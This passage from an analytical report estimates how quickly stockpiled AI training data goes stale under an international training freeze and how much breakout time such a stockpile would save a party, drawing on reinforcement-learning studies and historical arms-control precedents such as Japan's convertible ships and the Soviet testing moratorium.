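Zheng and colleagues tested a longer lag, 256 updates, on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, ordinary GRPO scored 2.6 to 10.6 points lower with old data than with fresh data. M2PO with old data scored higher than GRPO with fresh data for five of the models and half a point lower for the sixth. That comparison changes both the method and the age of the data, so the better method could be hiding some loss from staleness. The scores also come from the saved version of each model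 that did best on the tests, which makes unstable training look safer than it is.

Raw comparisons can exaggerate the effect of staleness. In *DORA* (2026), fresh rollouts were correct 58.9 per cent of the time and rollouts one version old 55.6 per cent, but the gap shrank to less than 0.6 points among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems produce longer answers, and the system is more likely to update the model before a long answer is finished, so older rollouts include more hard problems. Data that is one version old therefore seems almost as good as new. Longer reuse did reduce accuracy in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, where the average fell for all the algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16.

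In these systems, the model that generates the data keeps improving, staying a few steps or a few hundred updates behind the student. A stockpile of rollouts comes from a fixed model, so the lag grows with every update to the student.

Tian and colleagues came closest to testing a stockpile. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters for 4,096 updates and varied how often it generated new rollouts. The average score on five tests was 45.7 when the starting model generated all the data in advance, compared with 47.3 for standard GRPO, which generated new rollouts every four updates. Generating the data in two stages gave 46.1, four stages gave 48.0 and eight gave 47.3.

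Getting that close required changes to GRPO. Tian and colleagues allowed ratios up to 5 and ignored a whole bad answer if any of its tokens became extremely unlikely under the current student. They had found that training collapsed because of the text after such tokens, where the student was being trained on continuations of openings it no longer produced. Without these changes, training in four stages scored only 41.8.

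Another test used a smaller, fixed dataset of eight answers to each of roughly 40,000 questions. The model scored 44.2 after one pass in small batches, which took 1,259 updates, and 41.9 with the same data in larger batches, which took 157. The benefit of more updates outweighed the harm from the extra staleness.

The method worked better for some models than for others. With four stages, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.2, compared with 50.3 for standard GRPO. On programming problems, another model improved from 8.2 to 38.6 per cent with infrequent new rollouts and to 39.3 per cent with frequent ones. These models are all small by the standards of leading developers, and nearly all the tasks have answers that a program can check.

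### Distance and calendar time

The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness, because updates made at a higher learning rate move the model further. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate η together with S, the number of updates between new sets of rollouts. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest stable η was roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling S cut it by about half.

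They explain this by adding up how far the student has moved since the last refresh. As long as the student stays near the model that wrote the data, the bias is at most a constant times the sum of the learning rates over the updates since then. Song and colleagues also found that unstable runs collapsed after about the same cumulative learning rate, whatever the value of S. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before collapse. Rewards could keep rising until then, so a long period of improvement doesn't show that a run is safe.

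A stockpile is never refreshed, so S is the length of the whole run. If the relation extends that far, the stored rollouts can move the student only a limited total distance, and lowering the learning rate would let a party take more steps without moving the student much further. This is an extrapolation from experiments with unmodified GRPO. Changes like those of Tian and colleagues should raise the limit, but their results also suggest that an occasional refresh helps.

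Stored rollouts do not go stale while a party's training is frozen. If the party resumes training the same model ten years later, its first update will use on-policy data. After that, the data could go stale within hours. Tian and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 4,096 updates in about 13 hours on four H200 chips (the H100's successor), or a little over three hours per thousand updates.

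If a party builds a new model, its stored rollouts are off-policy from the start. The tolerated lags above don't apply, because those experiments always used rollouts from earlier versions of the model being trained. The party could still discard the rollouts with wrong answers and use the rest as traces.

### On-policy distillation

A party that has kept a strong teacher model may not need many stored rollouts. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates an answer and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to generate that token itself. This gives thousands of scores for an answer, where ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one, and the scores always apply to the student's current behaviour.

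*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares on-policy distillation with imitation of stored traces. A student model with 8 billion parameters first imitated solutions to 400,000 questions and reached 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps, using some 77,000 questions. Extrapolating from the first stage, the company estimated that imitation alone would have needed about 2 million questions to reach 70 per cent. To explain the difference, it cites the gap noted earlier, that traces don't show a student how to recover from its own mistakes, which then compound over a long answer.

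By Thinking Machines Lab's figures, the distillation stage took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 5 to 20 chip-days on an H100 running at 10 to 40 per cent of its peak speed. The Qwen team at Alibaba, whose result the company was trying to replicate, reported that distillation took 1,800 chip-hours (75 chip-days) to reach 74.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours to reach 67.6 per cent. Generating fresh data for a small student therefore takes little compute once training is possible again, and stored rollouts would save little of it.

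Storing the teacher's solution traces for the imitation stage would save more compute. Generating them took about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, ten times the teacher's work during distillation, and a party could generate them all in advance.

Thinking Machines Lab also tested the weakest kind of stockpile, a model's own unfiltered answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own answers became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The training updates from such answers cancel out only on average, so any single batch still changes the model slightly. After the first update, the remaining answers are off-policy, meaning they came from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

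A party could try to prepare for on-policy distillation by storing the student's answers together with the teacher's scores. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, studied how such records age. The result depends on which of two measures of difference the student minimises. With q for the teacher's probability of a token and p for the student's, they are

- forward KL = Σ q log(q / p)
- reverse KL = Σ p log(p / q)

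Reverse KL gave better results than forward KL with fresh data, but it deteriorated faster as the data aged, and forward KL eventually overtook it. Forward KL gives most weight to the tokens the teacher favours, which don't change as the student learns. Reverse KL instead follows the student's preferences, and after some training the student may favour tokens for which the party stored no teacher score.

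Much of the damage came from leaving the student's half of the comparison out of date. On the 2025 AIME, a basic version of reverse KL lost about 3.7 points each time the lag roughly doubled. Recalculating p with the current student cut this to about 0.4. Recovering a missing teacher score, though, requires running the teacher again. Storing a score for every possible token would avoid the problem, but it would take up so much space that a party would do better to keep the teacher's weights. With an assumed vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the 10^13 tokens in the previous section's example would need about 3 exabytes, compared with 40 terabytes for the text alone.

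### Tasks that become too easy

Stored tasks contain no answers from an old model, so they don't become off-policy as the student changes. They lose value when the student can nearly always solve them. If an attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the student succeeds with probability p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so this variance is a simple measure of how much the student can learn from a task.

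| Success rate p | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all get the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 92% |

Because GRPO rescales the scores, a small variance matters less, but a group of identical scores is still useless. At a 95 per cent success rate, two-thirds of groups of eight attempts are wasted, so the party must generate about three groups to get a useful one.

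The same arithmetic applies to tasks that are too hard. A problem that the student solves 5 per cent of the time teaches it as little as one it solves 95 per cent of the time, but the harder problem becomes more useful as the student improves. A party that stored tasks with a wide range of difficulty would therefore have some that became more useful as others became less so. The party would also need reliable answers to the hard tasks, which its existing models might not supply.

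Scores on the 2024 AIME suggest how fast tasks can pass through this range. The success rate rose from about 9 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024 to about 91 per cent for the improved R1 in May 2025, so tasks at that level went from mostly too hard to mostly too easy in about a year. If all the problems were equally hard, p(1 − p) would have been 0.08 for both of those models and 0.16 for the original R1, released in January 2025.

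Tasks can also become less useful when they are repeated. Thinking Machines Lab notes that models often memorise the final answer when they are trained on the same question several times with reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation is less vulnerable to this, because a teacher model grades every token the student model writes. In one experiment, the company trained a student on a single mathematics question for 20 steps, with 256 attempts at each step, and the student came close to its teacher's score on the 2024 AIME. Tasks would therefore stay useful for longer if a party also had a strong teacher model.

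If all training stops, existing models' success rates on the stored tasks stay roughly the same, so a collection chosen to suit one of them remains suitable. The data starts going stale again when training resumes, because a new model with better pretraining might be able to do many of the tasks easily from the start.

### When a better teacher appears

A stored trace doesn't change as the student learns, and training the student to imitate it minimizes a form of forward KL, the measure that held up well in Kang, Galim and colleagues' experiments. The trace's value depends on what else the party could train on. A solution written by the best model of its day is worth much less once a better model can write a clearer one or solve problems the old model couldn't.

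*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the teacher has abilities the student hasn't already met in training and the two have compatible patterns of reasoning. A higher test score alone isn't enough. These findings concern on-policy distillation, but the first condition should also matter for stored traces. If the student's earlier training already covered what the teacher knew, more of the teacher's traces would add little.

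DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a teacher model can fall behind, since an improved version followed four months later. According to Thinking Machines Lab, students with 7 and 14 billion parameters that imitated the original R1 scored 55.5 and 69.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME. An 8-billion-parameter student of the improved R1 scored 86 per cent. Its newer base model probably accounts for part of the gap. But the improved R1's student also led in the previous section's comparison, which used the same base model for both, though it was not controlled either. After four months, a stockpile of R1's mathematics traces would have been clearly inferior to one made with the improved version.

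Rewritten web pages should go stale more slowly in this respect. Generators with more than 8 billion parameters brought no further gain, so a better model does little to reduce the value of text that a party has already stored.

A freeze on training could preserve the value of stored traces while the freeze lasts, because today's best teacher remains the best if nobody anywhere trains a better model. The traces could still lose value in several ways.

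Longer reasoning or better search can still improve the output of an existing teacher model, so the newest traces in a stockpile may be better than the oldest. The stockpiling party loses nothing from this, because it can replace its early traces while the agreement is in force.

A freeze may also allow small training runs. Thinking Machines Lab's distillation stage used less than a fiftieth of the computation the MIRI draft allows without permission, although the draft's restrictions on research would cover some work of this kind. If developers could still improve existing models in particular fields, stored traces in those fields would continue to go out of date.

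A larger gap is that a state that never joined, or a party training in secret, could produce a stronger model. If it released the weights or sold access, parties to the agreement could lawfully use the new model to generate better traces. Their old traces would lose value, but their stockpiles would be more valuable overall once they had generated the data again. If it kept the model private, the others' traces would be as useful to them as before, but would no longer match the best that anyone could produce.

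Better algorithms could make the existing stockpile more valuable by extracting more from each trace. They could also make it less valuable by letting a student model learn quickly from its own attempts, because the student would soon surpass the old teacher and the traces would help only at the beginning. On-policy distillation had some of this effect in 2025, when it reduced the number of stored solutions needed to reach a given score.

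Under Plan A, each rise in the capability ceiling would bring better teacher models and make data from the previous level less valuable, until the long halt in the 2030s. DeepSeek's four months suggest that once an agreement lapses and rival developers are training again, stored traces could lose much of their advantage within the first year.

### Facts, software and tools

Some data ages because the world changes. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so text it writes from memory in the tenth year of a freeze contains no newer facts than text from the first. An operator can give the model recent documents or a search engine, which is still inference. The stored text will then be up to date when it is written and will age from that day.

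The party can update outdated facts later, though the training may weaken the model's other skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on internal company documents that the model had never seen. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 43 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 45 per cent. When ordinary conversation made up 30 per cent of the training data, the scores were 36 and 79 per cent. The company then used on-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, and the scores reached 41 and 83 per cent. A party could use the same method to add ten years of news to an old model, with the old weights as the teacher to help preserve its other skills.

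Mathematical data hardly goes stale, since a correct proof stays correct. Records of work with software go stale more easily, because a model trained on them might call functions that no longer exist or rely on websites that have changed. A party could store the old software along with the tasks so that the tests would still run, but the model would then be learning to use tools that people had stopped using.

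These records are also among the hardest to replace. Zheng and colleagues describe an AI agent repairing bugs from real software projects, where a single run could take more than 100 minutes and over 80 rounds of interaction with the software. A party would have good reason to store these records in advance, even though they go out of date faster than mathematical data.

The software for training and running models also changes. Stored rollouts usually include the probability that the old model gave to each token. Tian and colleagues point out that developers generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and that small numerical differences between the two make the rollouts slightly off-policy even when they are used immediately. A later version of either program could increase the mismatch. If a new model divided text into tokens differently, the stored probabilities would be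 useless, though the text could still be used.

The models used with a dataset can change within months. By June 2026, eight months after publishing its experiments, Thinking Machines Lab had retired the models it had named as teacher and student. Its updated instructions use a teacher with 9 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. This doesn't prove that the smaller teacher is better.

### The effect of a freeze on each kind of data

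The rates below come from small models and mostly from mathematics. The entries for tasks and traces are estimates from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's scores in 2024 and 2025.

| Stored data | What makes it stale | Measured or estimated rate | Does a training freeze slow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, for training the same model | The student moves away from the model that wrote them | Little visible loss at a lag of 256 updates with M2PO (Zheng and colleagues); 1.6 points behind standard GRPO after 4,096 updates (Tian and colleagues) | Yes, it stops until training resumes |
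| Rollouts, for training a new model | The student differs from the start | No measured rate; correct answers can still serve as traces | No, the loss comes from changing models |
| Student answers with teacher scores | The student comes to favour tokens without scores | With reverse KL, 0.4 to 3.7 points on the 2025 AIME for each rough doubling of the lag (Kang, Galim and colleagues) | Yes, it stops until training resumes |
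| Tasks with graders | The student nearly always succeeds | p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.048 as success rises from 50 to 95 per cent; about a year from too hard to too easy for problems at AIME level | Yes, for existing models |
| Traces | A better teacher appears | About four months in R1's case | Mostly, unless outsiders or permitted small runs produce better teachers |
| Rewritten web text | Better generators appear and facts change | Slow for style, since larger generators brought no gain; facts age with their subject | Only the part due to better generators |
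| Facts and records of software use | The world and its tools change | No single rate; slow for mathematics, faster for software | No |

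## How much breakout time a stockpile saves

A stockpile saves a party the time it would otherwise spend generating data after deciding to build a prohibited model. That could be anywhere from a day or two to most of a year, depending mainly on how many chips the party has. The estimates below are illustrative and continue the worked example, in which a teacher model writes 10^14 tokens and a student trains on the best tenth.

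### The calculation

More chips shorten some of the work of a breakout and leave the rest unchanged:

T = F + (G + R) / C

- T is breakout time in days.
- F is fixed time, meaning work that extra chips don't speed up, such as preparing software, finding faults and evaluating the result.
- G is the number of chip-days needed to generate the data.
- R is the number of chip-days needed to train on it.
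- C is the number of chips available.

If a share q of the stored data's value survives until the party needs it, the party has to generate only the remaining (1 − q)G. The time saved is therefore

qG / C.

The value of q ranges from 0 for a worthless stockpile to 1 for one as good as fresh data. The evidence on staleness suggests that q is high for rewritten web text and for traces from a teacher model that is still the best available, and lower for rollouts once training is under way. Nobody has measured q for a whole stockpile, so the table uses three values.

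The worked example gives G = 2.34 million and R = 175,000 H100 chip-days. The fixed time of 60 days is an assumption.

| Chips | Days with no stockpile | Days with q = 0.5 | Days with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,570 | 1,400 | 235 |
| 10,000 | 311 | 194 | 78 |
| 100,000 | 85 | 73 | 62 |
| 1,000,000 | 63 | 61 | 60 |

The same stockpile saves 23 days for a party with 100,000 chips and nearly eight months for a party with 10,000. It saves more than a month only for parties with fewer than about 78,000 chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. With that many chips, either company could generate all the example's data in one to three days.

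### Where the stored data comes from

A party with few chips gains more from a given stockpile, but also takes longer to build it. With 10,000 chips, a party needs 234 days to generate the data if it uses all of them, or almost 13 years if it can spare only 5 per cent.

Suppose a party devotes a share s of its chips to the stockpile for Y days, and has C₁ chips during the agreement and C₂ afterwards. The time saved is then at most

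q × s × Y × (C₁ / C₂),

provided that the project needs all the data. If the number of chips stays the same, 5 per cent of them working for five years saves at most 91 days. If the party has only a tenth as many chips after the break, the same effort saves up to 910 days.

The stockpile therefore matters most to a party that can run many chips lawfully but can train on only a few, as could happen in a covert breakout, where inspectors watch the declared chips. In the table, 1,000 chips with a fully useful stockpile finish in 235 days, sooner than 10,000 chips without one. Ready-made data could shrink a project enough that, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, intelligence services might miss it. It couldn't shrink the project to the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, because the training step alone would take those chips 30 years.

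### When generation costs no extra time

The formula adds generation time to the fixed time, but the chips could generate data while engineers prepared the training software. Suppose the chips would otherwise be idle for 30 of the 60 fixed days. A party with 100,000 chips could then fit all 23 days of generation into that period, so a stockpile would save it no time. A party with 10,000 chips would still save 204 days.

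Generation can also overlap with training, since a student can start on the first batches of data while the teacher writes more. This saves no time if both jobs use the same chips, because the total number of chip-days is unchanged. It helps if the party has chips that can run models but are too poorly connected to train one. With 10,000 such chips generating data and 10,000 other chips training the student, the two jobs take about 234 days if they overlap and 251 if they don't. A stockpile saves about 216 days with overlap and 234 without it.

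### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each entry gives breakout time without a stockpile and then with a fully useful one.

| Assumption | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 85 → 62 days | 311 → 78 days |
| Party keeps every token | 64 → 62 | 101 → 78 |
| Party keeps one token in 64 | 211 → 62 | 1,574 → 78 |
| Generation at 20% of peak speed, not 10% | 73 → 62 | 194 → 78 |
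| Generation at 5% | 109 → 62 | 545 → 78 |
| Training at 20% of peak speed, not 40% | 87 → 64 | 329 → 95 |
| Fixed time of 10 days | 35 → 12 | 261 → 28 |
| Fixed time of 180 days | 205 → 182 | 431 → 198 |

The time a stockpile saves depends most on how selectively the teacher's output is filtered. If a party needs 10^13 tokens of solutions to problems so hard that the teacher succeeds only once in 64 attempts, generating them takes five months even with 100,000 chips. Generating the same volume without filtering takes those chips about two days. A stockpile of hard, checked solutions therefore saves far more time than the same volume of ordinary text, assuming the project needs that many of them.

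How efficiently chips generate data is also uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, runs at 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, 100,000 chips would take 234 days to generate the example's data, so an inefficient party has more to gain from generating data early.

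A longer fixed time doesn't change the number of days saved, but it makes them less important. A party with 100,000 chips saves 23 days, which is about two-thirds of a 35-day breakout but about a ninth of a 205-day one.

### How long training takes in practice

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes unusually detailed records of its Olmo models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The training cluster had 1,024 H100s. Pre-training and the two shorter stages after it took 47 days, and post-training took nine.

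These records broadly support the training term in the formula. The chips ran at 41 per cent of their peak speed, close to the 40 per cent assumed here. At the reported rate of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the main pre-training run of 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken 32,500 chip-days. It took about 40,700, a quarter more, because of restarts after crashes and other engineering problems. The same increase in the example's training would add four days for a party with 10,000 chips.

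The formula is less reliable for very large clusters. It implies that 100,000 chips could finish training in under two days, but a model's updates must be made one after another. The Olmo team used about 8 million tokens for each update of the larger model. At that rate, 10^13 tokens would require 1.25 million updates, and finishing in that time would mean making one every 0.12 seconds. A party could use more tokens per update, but beyond some point that gives less improvement per token. Generation is much easier to split among chips because each answer is independent of the others. For a party with very many chips, a stockpile therefore replaces the work that was easiest to speed up.

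The largest models also need far more training than the example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives 3.6 to 16.5 million chip-days, at least twenty times the training in the example. If R were 8 million and G stayed at 2.34 million, the stockpile would shorten breakout from 163 days to 140 with 100,000 chips, and from 1,094 to 860 with 10,000. The stockpile saves as many days as before, but even the party with 10,000 chips now saves only about a fifth of its breakout time. A project of that size might also use more data or a larger teacher, which would raise G.

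Epoch AI calculates that at recent rates of progress, a training run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile for a commercial developer, who could do as well by starting later with better chips and algorithms. In the example, a party with 10,000 chips and no stockpile would need 251 days to generate data and train, which is close to that limit, while with a stockpile it would need 18 days. A freeze that slowed progress in chips and algorithms would reduce the benefit of waiting, so a party might then accept a longer project.

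### Generation and updates in reinforcement learning

In the worked example, generation accounts for 93 per cent of the chip-days. Measurements from reinforcement learning show whether that is realistic.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected earlier measurements of systems that wait for all rollouts to finish before each update. Generating the rollouts took roughly 70 per cent of the time in one system, 85 per cent in another and over 90 per cent when answers were long. In their own tests, it took 49 per cent on ordinary tasks and 58 per cent on tasks that required longer reasoning. If generation takes a share g of the run time and stored rollouts can replace a share q of generation, a stockpile can shorten the run by at most a fraction qg. Perfect stored rollouts (q = 1) would roughly halve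 the run on the ordinary tasks and cut it to less than a tenth of its length where generation takes over 90 per cent of the time.

Generation's share of training time can change within one project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for a pair of models. In the first stage, generation took 23 per cent of the larger model's time and parameter updates took 41 per cent. In the second, where answers were longer, generation took 87 per cent. The average attempt was about 3,700 tokens long, but some ran to the limit of 16,384, and waiting for those took most of the time. Stored rollouts would remove this wait as well as the computation needed for generation.

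Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much compute for inference as for training in the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. The example's ratio of 13 is therefore near the top of the observed range. The Olmo system already ran inference and training at the same time on separate chips, but Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the training chips were idle about 75 per cent of the time, waiting for rollouts.

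These shares are upper limits on what a party could save, because stored rollouts become less useful for training as the model changes. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that q may be fairly high for small models and familiar tasks, but there is no comparable measurement for large models learning new skills.

### Experiments use more compute than final runs

A developer also uses computation for trial runs, failed runs and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest includes spending on synthetic data, but the companies' accounts don't show how much. These are shares of spending, and final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP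 because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Morrison and colleagues report the compute used to generate data for Olmo 3 separately from the compute used for final runs and development. Final runs took 1.49 million chip-hours and development took 6.85 million. Generating synthetic data took another 4.87 million hours on a weaker type of chip, so the hours aren't directly comparable. Estimated energy use allows a rough comparison. Final runs and data generation each used about a sixth of the total, and development used two-thirds. The rollouts generated during reinforcement learning count towards final runs and development, so a stockpile could replace somewhat more than a sixth of the total if some of those rollouts could be stored.

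Experiments can be added to the formula as a further term, E:

T = F + (G + R + E) / C.

With the Olmo ratio of 4.6 chip-hours of development for each chip-hour of final training, E is about 810,000 chip-days in the example. The party with 100,000 chips then takes 93 days without a stockpile and 70 with one. The party with 10,000 chips takes 392 days without one and 158 with one. The stockpile saves each party as many days as before, but for the smaller party that is now 60 per cent of the total, down from 75 per cent.

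The amount of experimentation a party would need depends on what it already knows. The Olmo 3 team spent most of the 56 days applying a method it had worked out on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. A developer that had finished its experiments before an agreement began would have a small E, while one that had to find a new method might spend most of its breakout time looking for it.

Stored data might also reduce the experiments a developer needs to run. Epoch AI lists training on synthetic data from richer developers' models as one way developers with little compute catch up. A developer that trains this way can copy a result without first discovering how to produce it. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI. But Z.ai, also behind the leaders,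 spent about the same share as OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### What a party cannot store

Much of the fixed time is spent on problems that appear only when training starts. For Olmo 3, the imitation stage of post-training took two days, including trials of four learning rates and evaluation. The next stage needed about 18 hours per set of trials but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took five days, and the team lost at least one of them to similar faults. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pre-training, so they have to find suitable settings for each new base model by experiment, which a party can't do before that model exists.

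Failed training runs can also use a lot of computation. For the Cantonese models, the successful reinforcement-learning runs took 1,697 chip-hours, and failed attempts raised the total to 2,472. A team that had not trained a large model for ten years would probably have more failures, because its engineers would be out of practice and its software would be out of date.

New methods, which a data stockpile also leaves out, could save as much time as the stockpile does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. If one year of such progress cut the computation for both generation and training to a third, a party with 10,000 chips and no stockpile would need 144 days instead of 311. Two years of such progress would save nearly as much time as a stockpile alone, which would reduce the total to 78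 days.

Reinforcement learning on the improved model's own outputs also has to wait until training resumes. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make a better version.

Extra chips only partly shorten this practice, because a single attempt can take a long time. In Zheng and colleagues' software example, an attempt takes 100 minutes. If each of 1,000 updates had to wait for a new attempt of that length, practice would take 69 days no matter how many chips the party had. Asynchronous training would reduce the waiting, but 60 days of fixed time may still be too few for a party that wants a model to learn long tasks.

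### Why MIRI accepts a short breakout time

Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their agreement leaves too many chips in existence. They concede that a country might openly break the agreement and build superintelligence before others could stop it.

They accept this risk to keep the agreement politically viable and existing models in use. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a country that broke them. Verification mainly helps against secret violations. For open ones, they rely first on diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then, if necessary, on other means of disrupting the project. They say they may not have struck the best balance between costs and benefits, and that this balance could become less safe if developers found ways to improve models with much less training. They cite the growing use of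 inference as an early sign of this.

Stockpiles make the objection somewhat stronger, because the chips that a party keeps for inference can also generate its training data. But the effect is small compared with the decade or more of breakout time that destroying the chips and factories might provide. If a country needed ten years to rebuild its industry and ended up with 10,000 chips, a stockpile would save it 234 days out of nearly 11 years. Most of the loss in breakout time comes from leaving the chips in place, and a stockpile shortens the remaining time further.

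### Time to detect and respond

A shorter breakout matters if it prevents others from acting in time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines early detection as detection before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. This definition sets no number of days, since the number needed depends on how quickly the violator can finish.

Suppose other countries need 90 days to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out. In the original example, they would be too late to stop a party with 100,000 chips, with or without a stockpile. They could stop a party with 10,000 chips and no stockpile, which needs 311 days to break out, but not one with a fully useful stockpile, which needs 78. If they could act within 30 days, they would be in time in every case. A stockpile changes the outcome only when the response time falls between the breakout times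 with and without it, and that gap is much wider for the party with fewer chips.

The method of inspection affects how quickly governments can respond to a violation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods includes visits to count chips and cameras for continuous monitoring. If inspectors visited only every 60 days, a violation could go unnoticed for up to 60 days, and for 30 on average, before any government began to discuss it. Continuous monitoring could remove most of that delay at declared sites. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that even an agreement limited to mutual warning, with no cap on capability, would be useful. A stockpile could make such warnings less useful by leaving less time to act on them.

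Breakout time starts when a party decides to break the agreement, while the other parties' time to respond starts at the first sign of a violation. Generating data is lawful inference, so it may give no sign. A party with 100,000 declared chips could decide to break the agreement, spend 23 days generating data under inspection, and only then begin prohibited training. Already having a stockpile would shorten the time from its decision by 23 days without changing the time from the first visible breach. The same applies to a covert project that trains on hidden chips, as long as the party can still generate the data on its declared chips.

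Storing data in advance gives a clearer advantage when a party suddenly loses access to its chips, or has to generate the data slowly over many years, than when it withdraws in an orderly way. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal. If a party without a stockpile kept 10,000 chips running during that year, it could generate all the data in the example before it left.

The time a stockpile would save a long covert project depends on how much of the work is data generation. Suppose the project on untraced chips in *Introducing Plan A* took ten years and was limited throughout by computation. If data generation were a sixth of the work, as it was for Olmo 3 by estimated energy, a perfect stockpile would shorten the project to a little over eight years. If it were 93 per cent, as in the worked example, the project would take about eight months. The lower share is probably closer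 to the truth, because an intelligence explosion would require a great deal of research and practice by each improved model, but no one has measured the split for a project of this kind.

When an agreement lapses on a known date, two parties that each have 100,000 chips could both spend the last month generating data. A party that had been storing data for years would have a lead only if its project needed more data than its rival could generate in the time available.

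## How states prepared for the end of earlier agreements

Earlier arms-control agreements also restricted one step towards a military capability but allowed the steps before it. Japan built ships that it could convert into aircraft carriers, and the Soviet Union readied nuclear test sites during a halt in testing. The United States later kept crews and aircraft ready to resume testing, and Iran held enriched uranium. These preparations shortened the time a party needed to take the restricted step once the limits ended, but by very different amounts.

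### Japan's convertible ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 exempted auxiliary ships from its limits if they met several conditions, including a design speed of no more than 20 knots and no more than three aircraft. Japan then built submarine tenders, which supply and repair submarines, with hulls that a shipyard could later convert into carriers. *Submarine Tenders* (1943), a recognition sheet from the US Division of Naval Intelligence, lists one of them, the Taigei, with a top speed of 20 knots and three aircraft, the maximum allowed under both conditions.

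Japan laid down another tender, the Tsurugisaki, on 3 December 1934. Later that month it gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan converted the Tsurugisaki and its sister ship to carriers much later. The sister ship entered service as the Zuiho in December 1940. The Tsurugisaki became the Shoho a year after that, and American aircraft sank it within five months.

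The Taigei's conversion went worse because its hull turned out to be weak, and an American bomber hit the ship while workers were strengthening it, delaying completion. The finished carrier held 31 aircraft, whereas the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Escort Aircraft Carriers* (1943) lists 72 for Japan's purpose-built Shokaku class.

The United States responded to Japan's naval expansion by expanding its own navy, and in 1938 Congress authorised an increase of about 20 per cent. American intelligence officers had trouble tracking Japan's conversion of other ships into aircraft carriers. They still listed the Taigei as a tender in June 1943, more than six months after it had returned to service as a carrier. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Japanese Aircraft Carriers* (1943) mentions reports of converted tenders, liners and oilers whose appearance was unknown. Using existing hulls saved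 Japan construction time, but Japan still needed shipyards to convert them, much as a party with stored data still needs chips to train models.

### The Soviet return to nuclear testing

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a treaty. The United States had hurried to finish its experiments before the halt. One series that summer included 35 detonations, according to *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, an exhibit by the American weapons laboratory Sandia. American readiness to test declined during the halt, and in January 1960 the Defense Department decided it was no longer worth keeping the Pacific test site able to resume testing within twelve months.

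The Soviet Union kept preparing to test during the moratorium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, dates the first test tunnels at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya to 1960. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided in July 1961 to end the moratorium, over the objection of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Testing resumed on 1 September. Sandia counts 45 Soviet tests in two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

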